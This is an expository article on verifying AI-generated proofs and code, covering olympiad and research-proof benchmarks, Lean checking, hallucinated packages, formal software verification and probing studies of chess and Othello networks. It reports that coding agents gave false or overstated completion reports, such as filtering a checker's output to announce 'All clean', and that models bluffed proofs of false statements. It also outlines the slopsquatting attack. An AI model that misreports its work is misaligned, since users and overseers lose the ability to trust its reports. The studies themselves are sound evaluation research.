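The final answer is the easiest part of a solution to check, because a short program can compare it with an answer key. But a correct answer reveals little about the reasoning. Someone who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the sixes gets the correct answer, 1/4, but the same method also reduces 13/34 to 1/4, which is wrong.

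A written proof has to justify every step, but a fluent one can hide a step that isn't allowed. Here is a proof that 2 equals 1:

> Let a and b be equal, nonzero numbers. Multiplying both sides of a = b by a gives a² = ab, and subtracting b² from both sides gives a² − b² = ab − b². Factoring gives (a − b)(a + b) = (a − b)b. Cancelling a − b leaves a + b = b. Since a equals b, this means 2b = b, and therefore 2 = 1.

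The error is in the "cancelling" step, though that sentence sounds no different from the correct ones around it. Since a equals b, the common factor is zero, and it can't be cancelled because zero times any number equals zero times any other.

A proof checker such as Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical statements and their proofs, rejects the argument at this step. Lean's main library, Mathlib, has a cancellation rule called `mul_left_cancel₀`. Anyone who uses the rule must supply both the equation and a proof that the common factor isn't zero, and no such proof exists here.

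Writing the step as a division doesn't avoid this. Mathlib defines any number divided by zero as zero, so Lean allows dividing both sides by a − b, but the result is only 0 = 0. Simplifying the left side to a + b still requires a proof that a − b isn't zero.

### Claims of success at the 2025 olympiad

In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) measured how far models' written proofs fell short of the models' claims about them. They used the six problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), a contest for high-school students, and ran the first tests within hours of the problems' release. Eleven reasoning models tried each problem four times, producing 264 solutions. Four graders with olympiad experience marked the solutions out of seven points, with two graders for each solution.

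The best model, a May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 points out of 42, and seven of the 11 models averaged 2.0 or less. Three of the top four were released after the problems were public, so exposure to the problems in training may have raised their scores.

Human contestants usually know whether they have solved a problem, but the models almost always claimed that they had. The notable exceptions were two attempts in which o3 said it couldn't give a rigorous solution. In many of the proofs, the models skipped a crucial step by calling it trivial, or found a pattern in small cases and asserted that it always holds. Gemini 2.5 Pro often cited results that don't exist.

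In problem 5, the model QwQ correctly worked out that all even numbers satisfy the condition, but gave only the number 2 as its final answer. Petrov and colleagues attribute this to training that rewards a single boxed answer. A program that compared only final answers would miss both the good reasoning here and the bad reasoning in the 16/64 example.

Language models were poor substitutes for the human graders. o3-mini gave its own solutions an average of 19.5 points, while the experts gave them 0.9.

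A year after these results, GPT-5.5 scored 98.2% on the 2026 olympiad, according to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the testing platform MathArena. Automatic grading had improved too. GPT-5.4's grades for three models were within one percentage point of the final grades, although Gemini 3.1 Pro gave Claude Opus 4.6 66.1% when its final score was 47.0%. The human reviewers started from grades proposed by language models, which may have brought the final grades closer to the automatic ones.

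### Asked to prove something false

Grading a proof of a true statement takes an expert, but any claimed proof of a false statement is wrong, so a grader only has to check whether the model claimed to prove it.

Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025), in *BrokenMath*, built a test on this idea. They took more than 600 problems from 2025 high-school competitions and had GPT-5 mini turn each into a plausible false statement, using the official or a verified solution. A medallist of the International Mathematical Olympiad then refined the wording and removed alterations that were meaningless or easy to spot. In one problem, contestants had to prove that a certain polynomial has a nonreal root; in the altered version, the task is to prove that it has none. The final set has 504 false statements.

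GPT-5 did best, but it still "proved" 29.0% of them, while DeepSeek-V3.1 "proved" 70.2%. Three GPT-5 mini calls voted on the label for each answer, and the result matched human labels on 95% of 250 answers.

The models accepted false statements more often when the mathematics was hard for them. On problems that asked for a proof, GPT-5 accepted 21.5% of the false versions when it could solve the original and 47.7% when it couldn't. Users are most likely to need help with these harder problems, and least likely to notice a bad proof. Editing the conversation so that the false theorem appeared to be the model's own idea raised the rates further, by up to 15.6 percentage points.

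Telling models to check the statement first helped a good deal. It cut DeepSeek-V3.1's rate by 34.1 points, though mostly because the model proved the correct theorem without telling the user about the mistake. Asking two Qwen models how confident they were and using that to choose among 16 answers helped little or not at all.

MathArena has since built a harder version, BrokenArXiv, from research papers. It takes statements from abstracts posted between February and April 2026, alters them to contradict the papers, and asks models to prove them. A model passes if it rejects the statement or says it can't prove it. The table shows each model's failures alongside its score on the 2026 olympiad.

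| Model | Olympiad score | False research statements it claimed to prove |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.2% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 62.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4% | 83.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 60.7% | 85.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 51.2% | 86.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0% | 95.5% |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 44.6% | 90.8% |

GPT-5.4 could write nearly perfect olympiad proofs but still claimed to prove most of the false statements. Evidently, a model can be good at proving true theorems without being equally good at refusing to prove false ones. The gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 is encouraging because it shows that a developer can greatly reduce the problem from one version to the next.

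The test has only 87 statements, and they are false only if the original papers are right, which is likely but not certain for new preprints. The models also had no tools. These rates are from spring 2026, and GPT-6 and the current Claude models may do much better.

### Research problems and the cost of a wrong proof

In First Proof, mathematicians test models on problems from their own research with unpublished solutions. The first batch of ten problems, in February 2026, was informal. In the organisers' own trials, models produced confident proofs for all ten problems and got two right. OpenAI also published attempts at all ten. After experts had commented, the company thought at least five were probably correct, but dig.watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that one it had been confident about was wrong. People found some of the submitted solutions nearly impossible to vet,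 according to the Harvard Mathematics Department.

The organisers therefore made later rounds formal. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) describes a benchmark that tested four systems with a fixed grading process. For the third round, in October 2026, the organisers chose ten problems with proofs of at most 12 pages. According to First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026), each system got one attempt per question, and about 30 referees graded the results without knowing which system had written them.

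This round also penalised wrong proofs. Correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, while a blank page or an openly partial result got zero. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of the field, explains that this makes the burden of reading an incorrect proof part of the evaluation. Suppose a right proof scores 1 and a wrong one −1. A system that is right with probability p then gains on average only if

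p − (1 − p) > 0, that is, p > 1/2

Ordinary marking, by contrast, rewards the bluffing that Kalai and colleagues described.

First Proof (2026) reports that the best system, ProofCouncil, a harness that combines several models, got nine of the ten problems right. GPT-6 Astra on its own got seven. A system built on the open-weight model Kimi K3 got none, and the referees found major errors in everything it submitted. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) adds that a proof counted as correct if it scored 0.5 or better, and that the MerLean harness got four.

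Anthropic's entry, Siege, used the option to skip problems, leaving five blank and getting three of the other five right. GPT-6 Astra answered all ten and got seven right, so there is no sign that Siege's proofs were more reliable when it did answer. Five proofs are too few to settle this, but the referees did have five fewer to read.

*Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) gives a larger but less careful count, based on 200 mathematical conjectures sampled at random. Over three passes, models produced 55 claimed proofs and 70 claimed counterexamples. A language model checked these and rejected 15% to 20% of those from the first two passes and none from the third. Experts did not check the rest, so the true share of wrong claims could be higher.

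Even experts can have trouble grading such proofs. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) points out that after a single false step, the rest of a proof can be locally valid, with no obvious sign of the error. In *QEDBENCH* (2026), a study of university-level proofs, an evaluator wrote that a solution by Claude Sonnet 4.5 was wrong because it built something that a known result suggests is impossible, but the recorded score was 0.75. A Gemini 3.0 Pro answer to the same problem got 0.5 for finding the correct reference without explaining its main idea.

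Automatic reviews can also be unreliable. *Viva La Vida* (2026) describes a run in which Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly declared a problem solved with the value 3/5 and wrongly dismissed a known bound as too loose. All three reviewing models were recorded as rejecting the proof, but only two had judged it. The third call had failed with a software error, which the system stored as a rejection. The chess studies that counted cut-off answers as illegal moves similarly mixed two kinds of failure.

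### What proof checkers contributed in 2026

By late 2026 AI systems had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, with proofs checked by computer. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) lists two of them. One is the Navier–Stokes problem, where OpenAI's agents showed that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time. The other is the percolation conjecture that, on a grid whose links are open at random, no infinite connected cluster exists at the exact density where one is about to form. In November Claude and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The news site AIAIAI.FYI reports on its *Math* page that the Lean proof was checked in under 48 hours.

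The checker made the proofs credible without years of refereeing, though it didn't supply the ideas. Lean reduces a proof, however long, to small steps and tests each with a core program called the kernel. A reader who trusts the kernel doesn't have to search thousands of lines for an error such as a division by zero. People still have to read the definitions and the statement of the theorem, which are usually far shorter than the proof.

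A model can still cheat if the submission rules are loose. In Lean, the word `sorry` stands in for a missing proof, and the file compiles with only a warning. A model can also declare a new axiom that assumes what it was supposed to prove. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) bans both, along with a command that relies on compiled code outside the kernel. MathArena uses a tool called Comparator, which prevents models from using Lean's syntax to change the original statement's meaning.

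When a model has to submit a formal proof, failure also shows up as the lack of a verified proof, and nobody has to read a plausible argument to find out that it is wrong. In *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős and accepted only Lean proofs or disproofs. GPT-6 Astra settled two within the $300 budget, and the other models settled none. GPT-6 Astra's other 66 attempts used up the budget without a verified submission.

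Proof checkers require formal proofs, which are harder for models to write than ordinary ones. In spring 2026 GPT-5.5 proved 17.1% of MathArena's 41 research statements in Lean, though it gave the right final answer to 74.1% of a different set of research questions. Agents that alternate between writing and checking proofs can still do useful work at a large scale. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) reports that one such agent settled nine of 353 open Erdős problems, for a few hundred dollars per problem.

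Most new results still don't come with a full formal proof. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released work on 372 open problems, which Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) describe in *On mass-produced math*. OpenAI said it had fully solved 63% of the problems and solved special cases of another 27%. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level.

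### When the formal statement means something else

A proof can pass the checker even when its formal statement doesn't mean what the mathematician had in mind.

Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose someone translating it into the proof checker Lean mistakenly adds the condition that the even number must itself be prime. No even number greater than 2 is prime, so the statement covers no cases, and Lean will accept a proof of a few lines. The theorem would be valid, but it would not show whether Goldbach's conjecture is true.

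Lean's conventions can cause subtler mistakes. Lean defines division by zero as zero, so the statement that x/x = 1 for every real number x is false because 0/0 is 0. Subtraction on natural numbers also stops at zero, making 2 − 3 equal 0, so a formula that mathematicians would read as allowing negative numbers may become true or false for the wrong reason.

Four days after OpenAI's release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that its formal statements matched the original problems. Such mismatches have been reported on the website Left to Solve, which invites people to use AI agents on 45,232 open problems and checks the results by machine. News coverage repeated a count of 2,616 solved problems, but *Left to Solve AI Math Claims Face Verification Concerns* (2026), on the blog Number 10, reports that many of the accepted proofs address the wrong question. A visitor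 who sees only that the machine accepted a proof can't distinguish these from real solutions.

A program can easily find some mismatches between a formal statement and the original question. If the question has one right answer, Lean shouldn't accept proofs of two different ones, so *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* marks a formal statement as unfaithful when two different answers both compile. This check can't catch a statement that has a single provable answer but differs in meaning from the original question.

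For the rest, people have to compare the two versions. *ProofLoom* (2026) translates research on optimisation into Lean and uses a seven-point scale, written by two experts, for this comparison. A formal version with the wrong conclusion gets at most three points, even if its proof is complete, and one that assumes a central step gets at most five. A human expert and a language model rate each translation separately, and a second expert decides when they disagree. Human judgement is still necessary, but reading a statement takes far less time than refereeing a long proof.

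### When the answer key is wrong

Tests that compare final answers need a correct answer key, and the people who write the key also make mistakes. Chandra and colleagues collected 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, each of which would take a world expert about a day or less. They made sure nearly every answer was a hard-to-guess number or list of numbers, so that a program could compare a model's answer with the expert's.

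GPT-6 Astra, with web search and the ability to run code, got 49 right. Its score was lower at first, but when Chandra and colleagues and the experts rechecked several answers they had marked wrong, they found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions. The model's answers matched the corrected solutions in every case. It failed only one problem, which no model solved and whose solution depends partly on a play on words.

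A disagreement between a strong model and an answer key is therefore a reason to check both. Another study, *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), reports that expert regrading revealed broken evaluations in physics too. But rechecking only the answers where the model and the key disagree won't find mistakes they share. TheoPhysEval could contain such mistakes, because some of the experts had used AI tools to solve their own problems.

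The models also made real mistakes. Without web search, GPT-6 Astra wrongly rejected two solvable problems as impossible. Claude Opus 5.5 took the starting values for one calculation from a published paper, though the question gave different ones. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 took published formulas that were correct for five-dimensional spacetime and used them on a problem set in four dimensions.

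## Code: programs that do not run and packages that do not exist

Checking a written proof takes an expert, but anyone with a computer can run a program. Programmers can also do easier checks before running it and more demanding ones afterwards. The Python function below should return the median of a list, which is the middle value once the numbers are in order.

```python
def median(values: list[float]) -> float:
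    ordered = sorted(values)
    return ordered[len(ordered) // 2]
```

The function sorts the numbers, divides the length of the list by two, rounds down and returns the number at that position. Python counts positions from zero, so for a list of three the function returns the number at position 1, the middle one.

### Five checks on one small function

Each row of the table describes a version of the function that passes one check but is still wrong.

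| Check | Version that passes | What is still wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The code parses | The last line uses `/`, which doesn't round, instead of `//` | Half of three is 1.5, and a list has no position 1.5 |
| The types fit | The function imports a ready-made median from a package that nobody has published | The program can't start |
| The packages and functions exist | The last line subtracts 1 from the position | For 1, 2, 3 it returns 1 |
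| The tests pass | The original function, tested on lists of three and five numbers | For 1, 2, 3, 10 it returns 3 instead of 2.5, and it crashes on an empty list |
| A proof shows that the code meets a specification | The original function, for any list that isn't empty | For 1, 2, 3, 10 it still returns 3 |

The specification in the last row could require that at least half the numbers are no larger than the result and at least half are no smaller. This is a reasonable definition of a median, but for a list of even length it allows either of the two middle numbers, while most people expect their average. The same problem occurs in formal mathematics when a Lean statement differs from the question someone had in mind.

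Some type checkers report any import they can't find, but many projects configure them to ignore packages they have no information about. Type-constrained generation prevents a model from writing code with mismatched types, but it doesn't guarantee that the code will pass any other check.

A program needs only the position and the rules to judge a chess move, but the last three checks on code require a current list of packages, a set of tests or a specification. Passing a check means little if the list, tests or specification it relies on is wrong, and an attacker can change the list of packages.

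### Invented packages

Most programs use packages that other people have written. Python programmers download them from a public registry called PyPI, and JavaScript programmers use one called npm. Language models' answers often include commands to install packages, and sometimes those packages don't exist.

*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) summarises the best-known study of nonexistent packages in generated code, which Spracklen and colleagues published in 2025. They generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models from 2023 and 2024. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. The models invented 205,474 different names, 81% of which were each produced by only one model.

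An invented package usually does no harm, because the install command fails and the developer looks for another package. But if models keep inventing the same name, an attacker can find it by asking them common programming questions, then upload malware under that name. Developers who follow the model's advice then install the malware. *PackMonitor* (2026) describes attackers doing this at scale, choosing the names that models produce most often. The attack is called "slopsquatting", a term that *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits to Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation.

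Neither registry reviews first-time uploads, and Churilov estimates that a large search for invented names costs about $1,160. Unlike an illegal chess move, an invented package name can become valid, because a program that checks only whether the package exists will accept it once an attacker has uploaded it.

In April 2026, Churilov asked five newer models the same questions that Spracklen and colleagues had used: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. Depending on the model, between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages named did not exist, about the same rate as for the better commercial models of 2024. Every model had a higher rate in Python than in JavaScript.

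The five models invented 2,282 package names, and 104 of those appeared in the answers of every model. By Churilov's counts, these 104 names made up 2,699 of about 6,360 mentions of invented names, or 42%. An attacker who registered a few of them could therefore reach users of several companies' models at once, though the registries block or reserve some of the names.

Such registrations are rare. Within about six months, people had registered 25 of the 2,282 names, and at least one of the new packages contained malware. Churilov didn't inspect the contents of most of the others, and some may belong to researchers who wanted to stop attackers from taking the names. At least 23 other names that the models suggested had previously hosted malware, which the registries later removed.

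Churilov's checker made mistakes at first, and correcting them lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. The most common mistake was rejecting correct code because a package's name can differ from the name used to import it. For example, programmers install PyYAML but import it as `yaml`.

The only open-weight model in this test, DeepSeek V3.2, did about as well as the commercial ones, but small open models are still much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, some with fewer than two billion parameters, and found that 24.7% of the Python packages they named did not exist. Adding retrieved information to the prompt reduced that share to 11.5%.

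### Missing and outdated functions

A model can also name a real package but call a function that the package doesn't contain. For instance, Python's `statistics` module has a function called `median` but none called `middle`. Running the code exposes this kind of error at once.

Functions that used to exist cause more trouble. Older programs that use the numerical package NumPy often contain `np.float`, which NumPy's developers deprecated (marked for removal) and then removed in version 1.24. A median function that uses it works with older versions of NumPy but crashes with newer ones. The correct answer depends on the installed version, which users rarely mention.

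Models learn from a lot of outdated code. *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (2025) cites a finding that programmers eventually replace only 22% of the deprecated calls in their code. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) cites a study of eight Python libraries in which models used deprecated functions 25% to 38% of the time.

Telling the model which version to use doesn't eliminate these errors. According to *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026), GPT-4o solved 39.9% of 116 problems that specified a version, even with ten attempts at each. The best models scored 48% to 51% on a later test, *GitChameleon 2.0* (2025). One of its problems required a mathematical function from one of two packages, depending on the version of PyTorch, a machine-learning package. The coding assistant Zencoder failed this problem even though it could search the web. All these results are from 2025 or earlier, so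 they are weak evidence of how often today's models make such errors.

### Coding agents that report success too soon

Many developers now leave whole tasks to coding agents, language models that edit files, run commands and then report what they did. The developer may read only the report, but the software also logs every command and its output, so researchers can check the report against the log.

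Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports against the logs of real sessions that developers had agreed to share. In 37.2% of the reports, the log contradicted or did not support at least one claim. About a fifth of all the claims they could check were contradicted or unsupported, judging by the precision and recall they publish for an automatic detector. The sessions date from January to April 2026, and most used Claude models.

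An agent can do a job well and still miscount the files it created, so the 37% figure is not the share of tasks that failed. To see what agents got wrong, Yang and colleagues studied 339 claims that agents had admitted were false or unsupported after a user challenged them. In 69.3%, the agent had overstated what its work achieved. Only 6.2% misreported the result of a check. In one of those, the agent filtered a code-checking tool's output to show only the number of files checked, then announced "All clean". A later run found a formatting error.

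More often, the agent had passed a real check and then claimed something the check didn't establish. One agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the program the plugin had to work with. The test finished in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin would start without hanging. It hung when the user tried it with the real program. Another agent passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had sent its changes to the wrong repository. An agent makes the same mistake if it tests the median function only on lists of three numbers and then says it works for every list.

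Dealing with one of these errors took a median of three further messages from the user and between five and six minutes of the agent's running time.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, tracked such complaints over time. They used GPT-5.4 to search 20,574 sessions from September 2024 to April 2026 and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. In 22.6% of these episodes, the agent had misreported the status of its work. This share grew over the period while the overall rate of episodes fell, so false reports per session may have risen or fallen. The count excludes every false report that the developer believed.

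Tests with stricter definitions find far fewer false reports. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) compared four agents' claims of completion with hidden tests and confirmed 13 false claims in an experiment of more than 500 steps. Some of those are debatable. In one, the agent first said it had written both functions, but then said its own tests failed because a package was missing.

*Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) gave agents small tasks with a tempting shortcut that left the work unfinished. Each of the 14 agent set-ups had 12 runs, and most never reported success after taking the shortcut. These tasks are much shorter than most real work, and an agent has fewer chances to misdescribe a short task, so the 37% and these low rates can both be accurate.

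An agent's admission of failure seems more reliable than its claim of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), which asks coding agents to build and improve other agents, nine final reports lacked support in the log, and all nine claimed that the work was complete. None of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion conflicted with the log. In one of the nine unsupported reports, GPT-5.6 Sol vouched for a program whose final version it had never run.

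### Running the code and repairing it

A coding agent that runs its own code gets more help than a model that plays chess in Kaggle's Game Arena, which learns only that its move was illegal. Python's error messages usually give the line and the reason. An agent could repair the median function as follows:

1. It writes the version with `/` and runs it. Python reports that list positions must be whole numbers.
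2. It changes `/` to `//`, and the function passes the tests on lists of three and five numbers.
3. A test on 1, 2, 3, 10 reports that the function returned 3 when the right answer was 2.5. The agent adds a line that averages the two middle numbers.

If nobody has written the test in the third step, the agent has no reason to continue after the second. Running code helps the agent fix only the faults that cause an error message or a failed test. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that logic bugs, in which software breaks the unwritten rules of how it should behave, rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

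The false reports that Yang and colleagues found came from agents that could run commands and often did. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a study by Mehta in which four models made 1,750 attempts at 50 tasks. One model submitted an answer every time, but an independent check found it had solved only 44% of the tasks. It often made the same mistakes from run to run, so comparing the answers from two runs would have missed many of them. Most of the models also changed code that was already correct, so repair can introduce faults too.

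Running code is still much better than reading it. An agent that installs the packages it names will immediately notice an invented one, unless an attacker has already registered the name. But the user needs to know which checks the agent ran, and on what, because a report that "the tests pass" can be based on a lot of evidence or very little.

### What Claude proved about 123 libraries

A proof can cover inputs that nobody has tested. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with its partner Theorem.

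The project started from fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library large numbers of random inputs and check for crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz maintains such tests for many widely used libraries. Random inputs can cover only a tiny part of what a library might receive, since there are 2^128 possible inputs of just 16 bytes.

Anthropic and Theorem turned the expected outcome of each test into a formal statement about the compiled program. Claude wrote the proofs, and Rocq, a proof checker similar to Lean, checked them. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that each of 239 test programs exits normally on every input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a condition that the programmer wrote into the code).

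The proofs assume a mathematical model of a computer with a RISC-V processor, a fixed amount of memory and the Linux operating system, running one thread at a time. They don't cover the parts of a library that the test programs never call. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) adds that they don't cover problems with multiple threads, dynamically linked code or malfunctioning hardware.

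Some of the proofs apply to corrected versions of the libraries, because Claude found and patched bugs along the way. OpenNET reports hundreds of bugs, including a memory error in libexpat, a library for reading XML files.

If the median function were written in C as part of such a library, the project would probably have caught its failure on an empty list, because reading a number from an empty list is a memory error. It would have missed the wrong answer for 1, 2, 3, 10. Returning 3 doesn't cause a crash, so the proof would succeed unless the test program also contained an assertion about the answer.

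Other proofs cover more of what a program does. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, follows the published standard for its format. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind's agents proved security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal, including that each party can verify the other's identity. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which Lean checked. People still have to trust the specifications and processor rules that those proofs depend on, which run to about 26,000 lines.

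In *The proof is in the spec*, a post on the blog of the verification company Runtime Verification, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that writing the specification is now the harder part. The company sells this expertise, but the median example supports the claim, because the proof was sound and the answer was still not what most users would want.

Software outside the proof can also fail. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes random tests on a version of zlib that had a Lean proof. In 105 million runs, the proved code produced no memory errors, according to jmason.ie's post of the same name (2026). The tests found two bugs in code the proof did not cover, one of them a memory error in Lean's runtime, which every compiled Lean program needs to run.

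## Why a model can state a rule and still break it: theory and studies of model internals

A language model that illegally moves a pinned piece can often state the rule it broke. It can do so by reproducing a sentence found in many chess books and websites, but to follow the rule it has to work out where the pieces stand on a particular board, which squares they attack and what would change if one of them moved. An error at any of these steps can lead to the same illegal move, so the move alone doesn't reveal which step failed.

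### Four explanations for one illegal move

In the earlier example, a black rook on e8 pins White's knight on e2 to the king on e1. The table gives four ways a model could produce an illegal move in that position.

| Explanation | What went wrong | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The board is lost | The model has the rook on d8, where it pins nothing, and plays Nc3 | The move is legal on the model's own version of the board |
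| Legality is not worked out | The model has every piece right but never tests whether Nc3 exposes the king | The move is illegal even on the model's own board |
| A familiar pattern replaces the rule | Nc3 is a common developing move | The model obeys the same rule in common positions and breaks it in rare ones |
| The notation is garbled | The model settles on the legal king move Kd2 but writes Nd2 | The error disappears in another notation |

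The explanations can overlap, since a model may rely on familiar patterns because it doesn't work out whether a move is legal. Each has some evidence behind it. GPT-5 once put a knight on the wrong file, then reasoned correctly from that mistaken position. Marosi and Antal's small network had learned how the pieces move but only part of what check requires. In tests by Pleiss and colleagues, illegal moves became more common as positions became less familiar, while switching notation changed the GPT models' rates of illegal moves only slightly.

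Outputs alone rarely distinguish a lost board from a rule that the model didn't apply. For that, researchers have to look inside the network.

### How to read a board out of a network

*Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) proposed training language models on chess games because the true position is always known. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) applied the idea to Othello, a simpler game in which players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour.

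Othello-GPT was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. It received only the names of the squares played, with no board and no rules. On new games, its top choice was illegal 0.01% of the time. Memorization can't explain this, because a version trained without any games that began with a particular one of the four possible first moves had an error rate of only 0.02%.

To find out whether the network kept track of the board, Li and colleagues used a method called probing:

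1. They ran the network on many games and saved its activations, the numbers that each layer computes on the way to an answer. Othello-GPT has eight layers, each producing 512 numbers per move.
2. An ordinary program worked out what was really on every square after each move.
3. They trained a small classifier, the probe, to predict the contents of a square from the activations.
4. They tested the probe on examples it had not trained on, and compared it with a probe of an untrained network. The comparison matters because even random numbers computed from the moves carry some information about the board.
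5. They altered the activations until the probe reported a different disc on one square, let the network finish its calculation, and checked whether its moves fitted the altered board.

The best probe got 1.7% of squares wrong, compared with about 26% for the untrained network. This shows that the activations contain the board, but not that the network uses it, which the fifth step tests. After an edit, the network's list of likely moves contained an average of 0.12 errors when compared with the legal moves on the altered board. The list from before the edit would have contained 2.68. The edits worked just as well for boards that no legal game could produce.

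One weakness was that the probe was itself a small neural network, which might have computed some of the board instead of reading it. Simpler probes, which only take weighted sums of the activations, were wrong more than 20% of the time when Li and colleagues used them to label discs as black or white. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) removed most of this doubt by showing that the network encodes each disc as belonging to the player to move or to the opponent, which a simple probe can read reliably.

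Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the result to other networks in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*. They trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy.

### Karvonen's chess model

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, repeated the experiment with chess, using games played by people. The larger of two networks had 50 million parameters and trained on 16 million Lichess games, reading them one character at a time. Its moves were legal 99.8% of the time. By the tenth turn, every game in a sample of 100 differed from all the games in the training data.

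A simple probe identified the contents of 99.6% of squares, compared with 74.7% for an untrained network. That is a little less impressive than it sounds, because a board has 64 squares. If errors were independent, the probe would get the whole board right only about 77% of the time:

0.996^64 ≈ 0.77

Karvonen then deleted pieces from the network's internal board. For example, if the network was about to move the pawn on c2, he subtracted the pattern that stands for a pawn on c2 and left the text of the game unchanged. The edit raised the share of moves that were legal on a board without that piece from 40.5% to 92.0%. Without the edit, the illegal moves were usually moves of the missing piece.

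An edit that only made the network less likely to move that pawn could produce much of this gain. But the share of moves that were legal on the real board fell from 99.9% to 85.4% because the network moved other pieces onto the square where the deleted piece still stood, as expected if it treats the square as empty. The edits also blurred nearby pieces, which may be why 8% of the moves remained illegal.

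### The right board and an illegal move

These results make it possible to test whether a network that breaks a rule has also stopped representing the board correctly. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 chess networks and had a program play White against them. The program always chose the legal move that made an illegal reply most likely.

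The chess networks with the most training data made legal moves at least 99.75% of the time in ordinary games. Against one opponent, however, a network trained on 16 million Lichess games made an illegal move in about 38% of games, compared with 11% against an opponent that moved at random. When each game began with 60 random moves, the figure rose to 86%.

In another test, White chose moves that made the board decoded by the probe as wrong as possible. Even then, most illegal moves didn't come from an error in the decoded board. Only 2% to 19% of illegal moves would have been legal on that board in networks trained on 8 to 16 million games, compared with 26% to 58% in networks trained on 500,000 games. (One sentence in the paper describes these figures the other way round, but that reading contradicts the paper's conclusion.) Training on more games seems to make errors in the decoded board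 rarer, and most of the remaining errors then arise in choosing a legal move from the board.

Balogh and Jelasity conclude that in most of their networks the board has no causal role in choosing the move. Training a network to report the board as well as predict moves barely improved the legality of its moves. Their conclusion seems to conflict with Karvonen's edits, but they probed only the last layer, while Karvonen's probes worked best in the middle and later layers. Their results can't rule out that a network uses the board in its middle layers to choose a move and carries an unused copy to the last layer.

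*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes such a sequence, in which the network first updates the board and then uses it to predict legal moves. The activations can also contain signs of an error. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) trained probes on Othello-GPT that could tell legal moves from illegal ones and distinguish three kinds of violation: playing on an occupied square, trapping no discs and moving out of turn. They don't claim that the network uses this information. They also found that the average probability of an illegal move rose during the game, to 7.1% by move 58. This is higher than the 0.01% that Li and colleagues reported because it counts every illegal move the network might pick, while theirs counts only its top choice.

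### Legal turns on an incoherent map

A model can also make legal moves at a high rate despite a poor grasp of the situation. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example based on Connect Four, in which the grid has seven columns and 1,000 rows and play continues until it is full. A program that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, makes legal moves in more than 99% of positions because columns are almost never full.

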